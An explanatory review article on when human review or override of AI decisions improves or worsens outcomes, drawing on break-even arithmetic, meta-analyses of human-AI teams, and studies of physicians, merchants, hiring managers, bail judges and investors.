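# When Human Oversight of AI Decisions Helps and When It Makes Them Worse

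## What counts as overseeing an AI decision, and how is its value measured?

Human oversight of AI is any arrangement in which a person can approve, change, stop or later audit what an AI system decides. Governments use AI systems in policing and to distribute benefits, hospitals use them to identify patients who may have sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and armed forces use them to assess threats and recommend targets. Lawmakers often require that a person take part in such decisions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price noted in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that more than forty government policies in the United States alone do so. Many of these rules rest on the assumption that a person who checks a machine's decisions makes them better. To test that assumption, one has to know exactly what the person does and what to compare the result with.

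### Forms of oversight

The usual phrase is "human in the loop", which three legal scholars, Crootof and colleagues, define as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision". Someone who watches over the process as a whole is "on the loop", and a process that runs without either is "off the loop". The scholars use this definition of "in the loop" because regulators tend to think that way, but they call it misleading because people shape an algorithmic system in many other ways.

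Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the metaphor of a "human in the loop". It fits a remotely operated robot, whose sensors send information to an operator who sends instructions back, but not a system that decides on benefit claims, which has no such path. In everyday speech, keeping a friend "in the loop" only means telling them things. A company can therefore advertise a human in the loop when that person receives information and changes nothing. Two distinctions in the paper remove most of the vagueness: whether the person has control or only information, and whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or waits until somebody approves.

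Suppose a hospital runs a system that reads patients' records, estimates the probability of sepsis and decides whether to start treatment. In the tightest arrangement, a doctor must approve each decision before it takes effect. In a looser one, the system starts treatment by itself and the doctor can override it, which means replacing its decision with another. She can replace decisions in both arrangements, but if she is busy and does nothing, the system's decision takes effect only in the looser one.

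The hospital might prefer routing, where a rule fixed beforehand sends each case either to the system or to a doctor, and neither reviews the other's decisions. Doctors might take all the children, for example, or every patient for whom the system's estimate falls in the uncertain middle range. In auditing, a committee samples last month's decisions, compares them with what happened to the patients, and repairs or withdraws the system if the record is bad. This comes too late to help last month's patients but may help later ones a good deal. People can also set the goals in advance, for instance by deciding how many unnecessary treatments the hospital will accept to avoid one missed case, and leave the system to apply that decision.

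Delegation means letting the AI decide without a person reviewing each case. People can still set goals beforehand and conduct audits, so a hospital that stops signing off on each treatment gives up one form of oversight but may keep others.

Correcting errors is only one of the jobs a reviewer may have. Crootof and colleagues list others, including giving the public someone to hold accountable, respecting the dignity of the person affected, and slowing a process that might otherwise run too fast. A defendant may want a human judge even after learning that human judges make more mistakes. Accuracy measures only how well a reviewer corrects errors, and a reviewer who does that badly may still be worth having for another reason. But somebody should state that reason, because a reviewer who is there to be accountable needs different powers from one who is there to catch mistakes.

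### Three baselines

Researchers were comparing people with formulas before modern AI existed. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether clinicians using their own judgment predict better than a fixed formula. He found about twenty studies that had tested both. In one, from 1943, counsellors predicted new college students' grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview. The competing equation used only an aptitude test score and the high-school record. The counsellors roughly matched the equation for female students and did worse for male students.

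Four decades later Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 136 such studies. The formula did clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians did better in 8. "Clearly" meant a gap about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. Grove and Meehl were arguing for formulas, as Meehl had since 1954, but their selection rules favoured the clinicians, who were allowed more information than the formula and had more in a majority of the studies. All the studies concern health or human behaviour, so the subject matter is narrower than it may sound.

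Meehl asked which of two methods to use. Oversight adds a third, in which a person sees the AI's answer and can change it. The results can be compared with those of the person alone, the AI alone, or the better of the two.

In a hypothetical example, a doctor working alone decides 60% of cases correctly, an AI alone 80%, and the doctor with the AI 72%. The pair scores twelve percentage points higher than the doctor alone but eight lower than the AI alone. A hospital that publishes only the first comparison will appear to have shown that human oversight works, when it has shown only that giving a doctor an AI helps the doctor. Measuring the value of oversight requires comparing the pair with the AI alone, because that comparison shows the effect of adding a doctor to the AI. Here, adding the doctor lowers accuracy, and the pair's whole gain over the doctor alone comes from the AI.

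Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two results. "Human augmentation" means that the combination outperforms the person alone. "Human-AI synergy", or complementarity, means that it outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. They accept augmentation as the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because the only choice then is whether the person uses the AI. Where all three arrangements are possible, the fair comparison is with the better of the person and the AI, because there is no reason to combine them if the better one does as well alone.

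Much research tests only the easier standard, whether people working with AI outperform people alone. Of the 1,955 effect sizes (standardised differences in performance) that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) gathered in *AutoAnalysis*, only 171 included a test of the AI alone. Combinations outperformed people alone on average across the full set, but in those 171 they performed worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

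### The break-even sum

Three numbers settle whether review raises accuracy. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it decides correctly without help. Let *c* be the catch rate, the share of the AI's wrong decisions that the reviewer puts right. (An error that she notices and replaces with a different error does not count.) Let *w* be the wrong-override rate, the share of the AI's right decisions that she turns into wrong ones. After review the accuracy is

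a + c(1 − a) − wa

and so review improves matters only if

c(1 − a) > wa

The left side represents the AI errors the reviewer corrects, and the right side represents the correct decisions she makes wrong. For example, a reviewer who corrects 30% of errors and makes 5% of correct decisions wrong could be given 1,000 cases from AI systems of different quality.

| AI accuracy | AI's errors | Errors caught (30%) | Correct decisions spoiled (5%) | Net effect of review |
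|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 35 | +55 |
| 80% | 200 | 60 | 40 | +20 |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 45 | −15 |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 49.5 | −46.5 |

The reviewer's rates of catching errors and wrongly overriding correct decisions are the same in every row, but as the AI becomes more accurate, she has fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil. At these rates, she stops being useful once the AI's accuracy passes c/(c + w), about 86%. To break even at 99% accuracy while still catching 30% of errors, she would have to wrongly override only about 0.3% of correct decisions, or three in 990.

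Rearranging the inequality gives c/w > a/(1 − a). The reviewer must be more than a/(1 − a) times as likely to fix a wrong decision as to spoil a right one, where a/(1 − a) is the odds that the AI is right. Those odds are 9 to 1 at 90% accuracy and 99 to 1 at 99%. She therefore needs some way of telling the AI's errors from its successes, and the more accurate the AI is, the better she must be at telling them apart.

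Organisations seldom know *c* and *w*, because calculating them requires a record of the AI's original decision, any change the reviewer made and the correct answer. The number of overrides is easier to collect but is little guide to whether oversight helps. In the 90% row, the reviewer changes 75 decisions, and only 30 of those changes correct an AI error. True stories of reviewers catching mistakes are also weak evidence, since this row alone would supply 30 of them.

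The same calculation applies when a person reviews only some of the decisions. Suppose the 90% system can flag 100 of its 1,000 cases as doubtful, and those include 40 of its 100 errors. If the reviewer sees only the flagged cases, she catches 12 errors and spoils 3 correct decisions, for a net gain of 9 correct decisions. If she reviewed all 1,000 cases at the same rates, there would be a net loss of 15. This assumes that her rates are the same for different kinds of cases, which may well not be true.

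### Errors that cost different amounts

Counting correct decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad. Decision theory replaces the count with expected loss: multiply the cost of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. If each caught error saves an amount *B*, each wrong override costs an amount *D*, and reviewing one case costs *k*, then review pays when

c(1 − a)B > waD + k

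At 90% accuracy, the reviewer in the table spoils 45 correct decisions and rescues 30 wrong ones. Her review is worthwhile if a rescue does more than one and a half times as much good as a spoiled decision does harm, before counting her time. At five minutes a case, 1,000 cases take her about 83 hours. Even in the 70% row, where review works best, each extra correct decision takes an hour and a half of work.

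Unequal costs also change what the right decision is in a single case. Call it a false alarm when the hospital treats a patient who does not have sepsis, and a miss when it fails to treat one who does. If the probability of sepsis is *p*, treating carries an expected loss of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and waiting carries an expected loss of *p* times the cost of a miss. Treating is the better choice once *p* rises above the action threshold:

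p* = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for treating a patient is a one-half probability of sepsis. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to one tenth, and the hospital should treat many patients who probably do not have sepsis.

A careful reviewer can improve accuracy and still make the outcome worse. Suppose the system decides to treat 100 patients, each with a 20% probability of sepsis. The doctor correctly judges that each patient is probably fine and cancels the treatment. She is right about 80 of them, whereas the system would have been right about 20. But if each false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and each miss as a loss of 9, the system's 80 false alarms would have produced a loss of 80, while her 20 misses produce a loss of 180.

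She accepted the system's probability but applied a different threshold. A threshold depends on how much each kind of error matters. Survival rates and side effects are relevant to that, but facts alone can't settle how much unnecessary treatment is worth one avoided death. That is a value choice, meaning a choice about what matters and how much. A reviewer may therefore override the AI because she thinks it has the facts wrong or because she weighs the errors differently. A log that records only "overridden" doesn't show which reason applied.

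### Why the two rates move

Reviewers make two opposite kinds of error. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, lowers the catch rate. For example, a pilot may follow a faulty warning that the other instruments contradict, or overlook a failing engine because no warning came. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from a machine that one would accept from a person, raises the wrong-override rate.

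A reviewer who accepts everything has a catch rate and a wrong-override rate of zero, so the result is exactly as accurate as the AI alone and the time spent on review is wasted. The result can still be less accurate than her own unaided decisions, because she may give up answers she would have got right. Aversion, by contrast, can make the result less accurate than the AI alone. When the AI is 90% accurate, each percentage point added to the wrong-override rate spoils nine correct decisions in a thousand, while each point added to the catch rate corrects one error. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical will probably raise both rates, and at that level of accuracy the catch rate needs to rise nine times as much as the wrong-override rate to break even.

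In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the catch rate tends to fall, with chemical plants and aircraft cockpits in mind. She observed that engineers automate whatever they can and leave the operator the rest, which mostly means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Skills fade without use, so an operator who takes over in an emergency is out of practice just when the situation calls for more skill than usual. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled a process by hand would sometimes come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Citing earlier laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge also held that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making the operator keep a log does not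 solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the work better than the operator, then asked the operator to check that the system is working properly. She called this "an impossible task". If the computer makes the decisions because human judgement is not adequate, the operator has no sound basis for telling which of them to accept.

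The paper argues from cases and earlier studies and does not measure catch rates. It does expose a weakness in the table above, which keeps the catch rate at 30% however good the AI becomes. If Bainbridge is right, greater reliability reduces c(1 − a) in two ways, because there are fewer errors to catch and the overseer, being less practised and less alert, catches a smaller share of them. She also mentioned a plant with the opposite problem, where operators would switch the process to manual during the night shift unless managers were present. She recommended alarms, regular periods of manual control and practice on simulators. She thought the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, might require the greatest investment in training.

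## Does adding a human improve decisions whose right answer is known?

When experimenters know the right answer to every case, such as which species of bird a photograph shows or whether a hotel review is fake, they can score a person, an AI and the two together. Researchers have made this comparison in well over a hundred experiments. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two alone, but the results varied enormously, and in some experiments the pair beat both.

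### The average result

In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled the results of experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. Their search found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These described 106 experiments with 370 effect sizes, since many experiments had several versions or measured more than one thing.

Accuracy on bird photographs and errors in predicted house prices are measured in different units, so the meta-analysis uses Hedges' g to compare them. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a correction for small samples. For example, if people average 60% alone and 66.4% with an AI, and the standard deviation is ten points, g is about 0.64. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

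On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an AI did better than about 74% of people without one. But the combinations did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Journals may prefer to publish successes. Vaccaro and colleagues found signs of this in the comparison with people alone, so 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs in the comparison with the better party, where a preference for successes would make the loss look smaller than it is. But that comparison also puts the combinations at a disadvantage, because researchers identify the better party after seeing the results. An organisation that has to choose in advance may pick the wrong one.

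Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation in results reflects real differences between the effects rather than chance differences between participants, so the average of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any one workplace. Knowing which kinds of experiment produced gains is more useful.

### Who is better at the task

Whether adding a person helps depends most clearly on whether people or the AI perform better alone. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made performance worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). Where people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = +0.46). A simple compromise between the two answers can't explain this gain, since it would never beat the better of the two.

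Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the contrast with an experiment that varied the task but kept the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy the same. Participants saw the AI's answer and, in some versions, how accurate it was on that type of case. They had difficulty spotting fake hotel reviews but not recognising birds.

The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks, so by the break-even rule a reviewer had to be about 2.7 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Participants achieved this on the bird task but not on the review task. We can roughly calculate how far apart the two tasks were by assuming that the person and the AI make mistakes independently, and that the person keeps any answer on which both are right. The outcome then depends on how often exactly one of them is right, and how often the person sides with the right one.

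| | Fake reviews | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55% | 81% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 69% | 90% |
| Cases where exactly one is right | 48% | 36% |
| Share of these needed to match the better party | 69% | 61% |
| Share the participants got right | 60% | 86% |

The first three rows are results, and the last three are calculated under those assumptions. In the fake-review task, participants chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's about 60% of the time, whereas always siding with the AI would have given them 69%. In the bird task, they needed to choose correctly 61% of the time to match their unaided accuracy, and they reached about 86%.

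Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI on it, and the figures are consistent with this. The loss where the AI is stronger bears directly on oversight as lawmakers usually imagine it, because in more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

The difference between decision tasks and creation tasks was also statistically significant. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, where participants produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, the combinations did better (g = +0.19). That gain could be due to chance, since it is based on only 34 effect sizes and the confidence interval runs from −0.09 to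 0.48.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people and AI do better together on creative tasks because they can divide the work. In writing a report, for example, the person can supply the insight while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, each produced a complete answer and the person then chose between them. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a later meta-analysis, also found small but consistent gains on creative tasks when people worked with generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), although people and AI performed about equally on average. Approving or rejecting an AI's decision is a decision task, so these gains may not carry over to it.

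### Practice and feedback

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing people how confident the AI was or from explaining its answers, though designers had put much effort into both. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspected that participants never had the chance to learn how to use this information. They coded how each of the same 74 studies had treated its participants. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition.

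When participants got explanations without feedback, the human-AI combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the combination did better (g = +0.30), although that estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues think this suggests that explanations help once people can check, over repeated cases, whether the AI's plausible reasons accompany correct answers.

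The evidence on feedback is correlational. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways too. In three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow individual cases, participants did learn to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Following the AI more closely brings a person up to its level, but to do better than the AI, the person must also learn which of its answers to reject. Still, a laboratory test without feedback may be a poor guide to how a radiologist performs when she finds out every week which of last month's scans showed tumours, and is probably a better guide to the performance of an official who never hears what happened to the people whose claims she refused.

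### Experiments with generative AI

The meta-analysis only covers studies up to June 2023. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) caution in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that most of its experiments took place before today's large language models and often used simple systems that sort cases into categories. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on supervising advanced AI, the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall effect. That may mean that human-AI combinations were improving, or only that a smaller set of studies gives a less precise estimate.

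In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier set, and found the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In 54 experiments, however, they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces this shortfall to 0.20. The intervals of the old and new estimates overlap, so the shortfall has not clearly grown, but better AI had not removed it.

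AI systems did nearly all the work for this review, from searching to copying out the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each step. A second AI, from a different family of models, agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no errors in the numbers copied from the 30 papers it checked. These checks were small, and two AI systems can miss the same errors. Peer review also takes time, so some of the models tested were probably out of date when the results appeared.

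Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers treat this as something to test in future experiments, because they examined many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. Their 2024 data included only three experiments with a fixed division of labour. Those averaged a gain of 0.22, but the interval was wide enough to include a substantial loss.

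Berger and colleagues also mention well-documented gains over both the person alone and the AI alone when the two judge each case separately and a formula combines their judgments. So the person's judgment often contains something the AI lacks. It tends to get lost when the person sees the AI's answer and combines the two judgments herself.

### Adjusting a machine's judgment

Two experiments isolate the step where a person changes a machine's answer. The first is about detecting lies, which earlier research found laypeople do about as well as guessing. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) gave 373 participants ten short statements each about events such as an operation or a car accident. Half of the statements were lies. Each statement came with a verdict presented as an AI lie detector's, but the researchers had produced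 the verdicts themselves. They made the verdicts right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% for others, and told participants which figure applied. Participants then gave their own verdict on the same sliding scale the detector used, from certain lie to certain truth.

The researchers measured success by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgment scores 1. The accurate detector scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after participants adjusted its verdicts. Participants using the poor detector scored 0.57, compared with 0.54 for the detector alone, a difference small enough to be chance.

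Participants made decisions worse mainly by weakening the detector's lie verdicts. When the accurate detector classified a statement as a lie, they moved the verdict towards "true" by an average of 17 points on a 100-point scale. When it classified a statement as true, they moved the verdict the other way by only about three points. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless given a reason not to, and that calling somebody a liar has social consequences for a person but not for a machine. Participants who thought they were better at the task than the detector also changed its verdicts more.

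The main finding, that people resisted confident accusations most, is less certain than the overall loss. People who always give moderate answers will end up further from an extreme verdict than from a mild one, regardless of their opinion of the detector. The researchers also assigned the detector's confidence at random, so it did not help participants identify wrong verdicts, as a real detector's confidence might. Participants received a flat fee. The experiment shows that they did clearly worse than the AI alone. No group judged the statements unaided, but 0.76 is probably far better than participants would have managed by themselves.

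In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students at a technical university, to estimate how American high-school students had ranked in a national maths test. They paid participants for accuracy. Each profile listed nine facts about a student, including family background and favourite subject. Participants chose between an estimate from a statistical model and one from another person. The researchers had matched the two estimates to within two percentile points, and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 points on average. One group had to submit the chosen estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it freely.

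Participants chose the algorithm over the equally good human 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer unchanged, and seven percentage points more often when they could change it. They also felt more confident in the results when they could change the answer, but their changes made the estimates less accurate. Sele and Chugunova wrote on Oxford Law Blogs that the monitors had failed as an emergency brake. Participants were less likely to change the estimates with the largest errors than those with smaller ones, and changed them by less when they did.

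A likely reason is that participants had the same nine facts as the model. If a student's profile led the model to an error, it probably misled the participants too, and nothing in the profile would have revealed the error. A teacher who knew the student might have done better. The participants also got no feedback during the experiment. Sele and Chugunova left it out because many real users of such systems don't get it either.

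### Drafting and editing

Professional writing has no single right answer, but expert graders can score it. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks with one of 13 language models, ranging from early to much stronger ones. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by 8%.

Quality did not improve in the same way. In *Human Review as the AI Bottleneck*, a blog post on the experiment, Fuqua (2026) gives the grades on a seven-point scale. People without AI averaged about 3.5. Work that people submitted with a model's help scored about 4.35, whether the model was weak or strong. The strongest models working alone averaged above 6 on tasks that did not involve using several tools.

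People improved the weaker models' imperfect drafts, and the result was better than either's work alone. With the strongest models, adding a person lowered the grade by more than a point and a half. Fuqua thinks that people edit unfamiliar work back towards what they are used to seeing, removing blunt judgments and adding caveats, but the grades alone don't establish that. Some participants may never have got such good drafts out of the model. Others may have stopped once the work seemed good enough, using the better model to save time rather than improve the result, which would fit the 8% a year.

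The flat line does not hold for every kind of work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations and their speed by 12.3%. The gains were four times as large for the less skilled translators. More of the model's improvement survived the translators' editing, perhaps because they can compare every sentence of a draft with the original.

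### Physicians with language models

In medicine, the best-known result comes from a randomised trial that Goh and colleagues published in 2024. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the design. Fifty physicians, 26 senior and 24 in training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use the language model GPT-4. Graders scored the list of possible diagnoses, the reasons for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 92%, according to Margondai and colleagues.

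The physicians could consult a chatbot, but they were not shown its finished diagnosis and asked to approve it. Their low score of 76% may therefore reflect good advice they never requested as much as good advice they rejected. GPT-4 is also an old model by now. The trial is best read as early evidence that access to a strong tool does not automatically make experts perform as well as the tool.

Other results from the same period are more favorable to physicians. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a review of 83 studies, most of which tested models from GPT-4's generation or earlier. The models got 52.1% of diagnoses right, about the same as non-specialist doctors, while experts scored 15.8 percentage points higher. The 2024 meta-analysis suggests that combining physician and model should bring gains when the physician is that far ahead. *No significant differences between large language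 model prompting strategies and human experts* cites McDuff and colleagues, who found that physicians diagnosed more accurately with a language model than with ordinary searches or no help. It also cites Brodeur and colleagues, who found that a newer model, built to reason at length before answering, outperformed physicians on several tests, including real emergency cases. So the model may have overtaken the physician within a few years, which would change how much a physician's review can be expected to help.

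A more recent study with an AI-alone arm favoured the combination. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared three sets of explanations for families of patients dying in intensive care: texts written by physicians, drafts written by a chatbot, and chatbot drafts revised by physicians. The revised drafts received the highest ratings for medical validity, and for empathy from both health professionals and laypeople. On a five-point scale, they scored 0.3 points higher than the physicians' own texts for validity and 1.1 points higher for empathy.

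This is a creation task, the kind for which the meta-analysis found more promising results. The study was not a randomised trial, the scenarios were simulated, and none of the professional raters was a certified intensive-care specialist. The raters also saw only the finished texts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the physicians' corrections and how much from writing in two stages. Even so, human editing improved good AI drafts here, whereas it made the strongest models' work worse in Merali's experiment with consultants and managers.

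### What the tests leave out

The AI and the physician in the experiment both start from a written case, after another physician has examined the patient and chosen what to record. The test therefore cannot measure whether a doctor would notice that a patient winces when he sits down or ask a question that nobody had thought to ask. Access to information the AI lacks is one of the main reasons for keeping a person involved, and most of these experiments exclude it by design.

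The AI's score may also be too high. *Quo Vadis, AI-Empowered Doctor?* cites a test in which GPT-4 did significantly worse on unpublished cases than on published ones, some of which may have been in its training data. Tests may also understate how well doctors perform. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 published hospital cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists facing unusually difficult cases, and the researchers had barred them from searching for information or asking colleagues, so the result is little evidence of how the AI would compare with a specialist who could consult others.

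Besides diagnosing patients correctly, doctors have to communicate with them. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a review of studies from 2020 to 2025, found that raters often judged AI replies to patients clearer and more empathetic than physicians' replies. The studies covered short written exchanges and had no data on lasting trust, safety or health outcomes. The ratings therefore don't capture benefits such as a patient taking her pills because she trusts her doctor.

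An AI that does well on ordinary cases may also fail badly on an unusual one, and the person may follow its wrong answer. In an experiment with management consultants that Margondai and colleagues cite, AI improved work on tasks within its abilities. But on a task just outside them, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to be correct than consultants without it.

Rare failures are harder still to measure, because small tests seldom contain any. If the AI makes a catastrophic error in one case out of a thousand, an experiment of 30 cases has about a 3% chance of including one. Even then, the error would barely change average accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that people may be worth including to guard against such errors, even where they lower average accuracy.

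Suppose a reviewer adds a net 15 ordinary errors per thousand cases. Suppose also that one of those cases contains an error as bad as 100 ordinary ones, and that she catches such errors half the time. On average, she prevents harm equal to 50 ordinary errors and causes harm equal to 15. She does more good than harm as long as she catches more than 15% of the severe errors. We can't assume reviewers will do so, since Sele and Chugunova's participants were least likely to adjust the worst estimates. Margondai and colleagues recommend measuring the catch rate by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many the reviewers find.

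## What happens when people review or override algorithms at work?

In laboratory tests, the person and the AI usually get the same facts, but at work the person often also has private information, meaning relevant facts that the AI lacks. A bail judge reads a report full of details that the risk score leaves out, and a merchant may have heard that mechanics are asking for a new part. The usual argument for letting people override the AI is that they can use this information. Studies of merchants, hiring managers and judges have found that overrides made results worse on average, but they also found some people and some kinds of case for which the argument seems to hold.

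### What overrides did on average

A retailer of replacement car parts ran an experiment in which its merchants could override the recommendations of a data-driven tool. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

Hiring managers who more often overrode a job test ended up with employees who left sooner. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, and a manager made an exception if, for example, she hired a yellow applicant while a green one went without a job. An early version of the paper reports that across 131 locations, new employees stayed about 15% longer once the test was in use. The shorter stays under managers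 who made more exceptions suggest that these managers weren't generally spotting something the test had missed. Managers weren't randomly assigned to make exceptions, so those who made more may have differed in other ways, but the study compared managers with similar pools of applicants.

The most detailed study concerns bail, the decision whether to release a defendant before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The law there allowed judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The judges received a risk score and a recommendation for each defendant. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

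Some judges may have overridden the tool only because they applied a different threshold, not because they disagreed with it about who was risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared the misconduct of those defendants with the misconduct to be expected from the 80% whom the tool scored as safest. (Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done, so they estimated it from the results of more lenient judges, who received similar cases more or less by chance.)

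At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's would have. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the standard error on the second figure is 14 percentage points. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everybody.

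The algorithm still outperformed 91% of judges when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. This weighting addresses the objection that judges were pursuing something else, such as preventing violence rather than missed court dates. The more accurate judges also tended to produce smaller racial disparities, so the inaccurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

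Newer but weaker evidence comes from private investors. Moss, Wegner and Zechman (2026) analysed 3,141 conversations from the first half of 2024 between investors and an AI adviser built on ChatGPT models. The adviser proposed portfolios, and investors could ask for changes, name particular shares, and buy the portfolio or ignore it. Swedroe summarises the results in *AI Meets DIY*.

The study measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns. A portfolio that earns five percentage points more than a safe asset, with a standard deviation of ten points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Over two quarters, each additional message from the investor was associated with a 2.1% lower ratio, and naming a share was associated with a 9.5% lower one. A 9.5% drop would take the ratio in the example from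 0.5 to about 0.45, which would happen if the standard deviation rose from ten points to eleven and the return stayed the same. In the study, too, the lower ratios came from higher risk rather than lower returns.

These are correlations, and people who write many messages may have wanted riskier shares from the start. The researchers also found that the last portfolio in a long conversation did worse than the first, which is stronger evidence because it compares portfolios from the same investor. But the investor may have wanted the extra risk. Someone who keeps most of his savings in a bank could sensibly ask for a volatile portfolio, and that choice would look like a failure if judged by the Sharpe ratio.

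Investors' choices among the finished portfolios are harder to defend. They bought about one in ten, and the ones they bought had lower Sharpe ratios than the ones they didn't buy. Purchases also varied with factors unrelated to the quality of the portfolio. The odds of a purchase were 43.2% higher when the adviser's wording was positive rather than neutral, and 61.6% higher when the conversation ended while the stock market was open.

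### Where overrides helped

Merchants' overrides at the car-parts retailer lowered profits on average, but they raised profits on products in their growth stage. The losses came from mature and declining products. Private information plausibly explains the difference, since a tool that learns from past sales has little data on a new part, and a merchant who talks to suppliers and garages may know more. After ten years of steady sales, the data probably already includes most of what the merchant knows. If this explanation is right, the retailer should let merchants override the tool only for growing products. This simple form of routing doesn't require judging which merchants are good.

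The exceptions in the bail study were the judges, about 10% of them, who did better than the algorithm would have at the same release rate. The data were too noisy to identify each of these judges with confidence, so Angelova and colleagues split the judges into a group that was more likely to outperform the algorithm and a group of all the others. The first group reduced misconduct by 1.5 percentage points relative to the algorithm, while the second increased it by 3.5. The difference wasn't just luck, because a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted her performance in the second half fairly well.

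The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for defendants who looked much the same on the facts the tool used. Years of experience made no clear difference. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but nothing else about the judges' backgrounds predicted which group they were in.

To test whether information the tool lacked explained the difference, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's decisions using only the facts the original tool had. The predicted decisions were about equally good for both groups, and slightly worse than the tool's. The better judges' real decisions were better than their predicted ones, while the other judges' were worse. So the difference seems to come from how judges used what the tool left out.

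Most of the extra facts, or "private information," that judges used were in the same printed report that showed the score. Judges usually made up their minds from that report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes.

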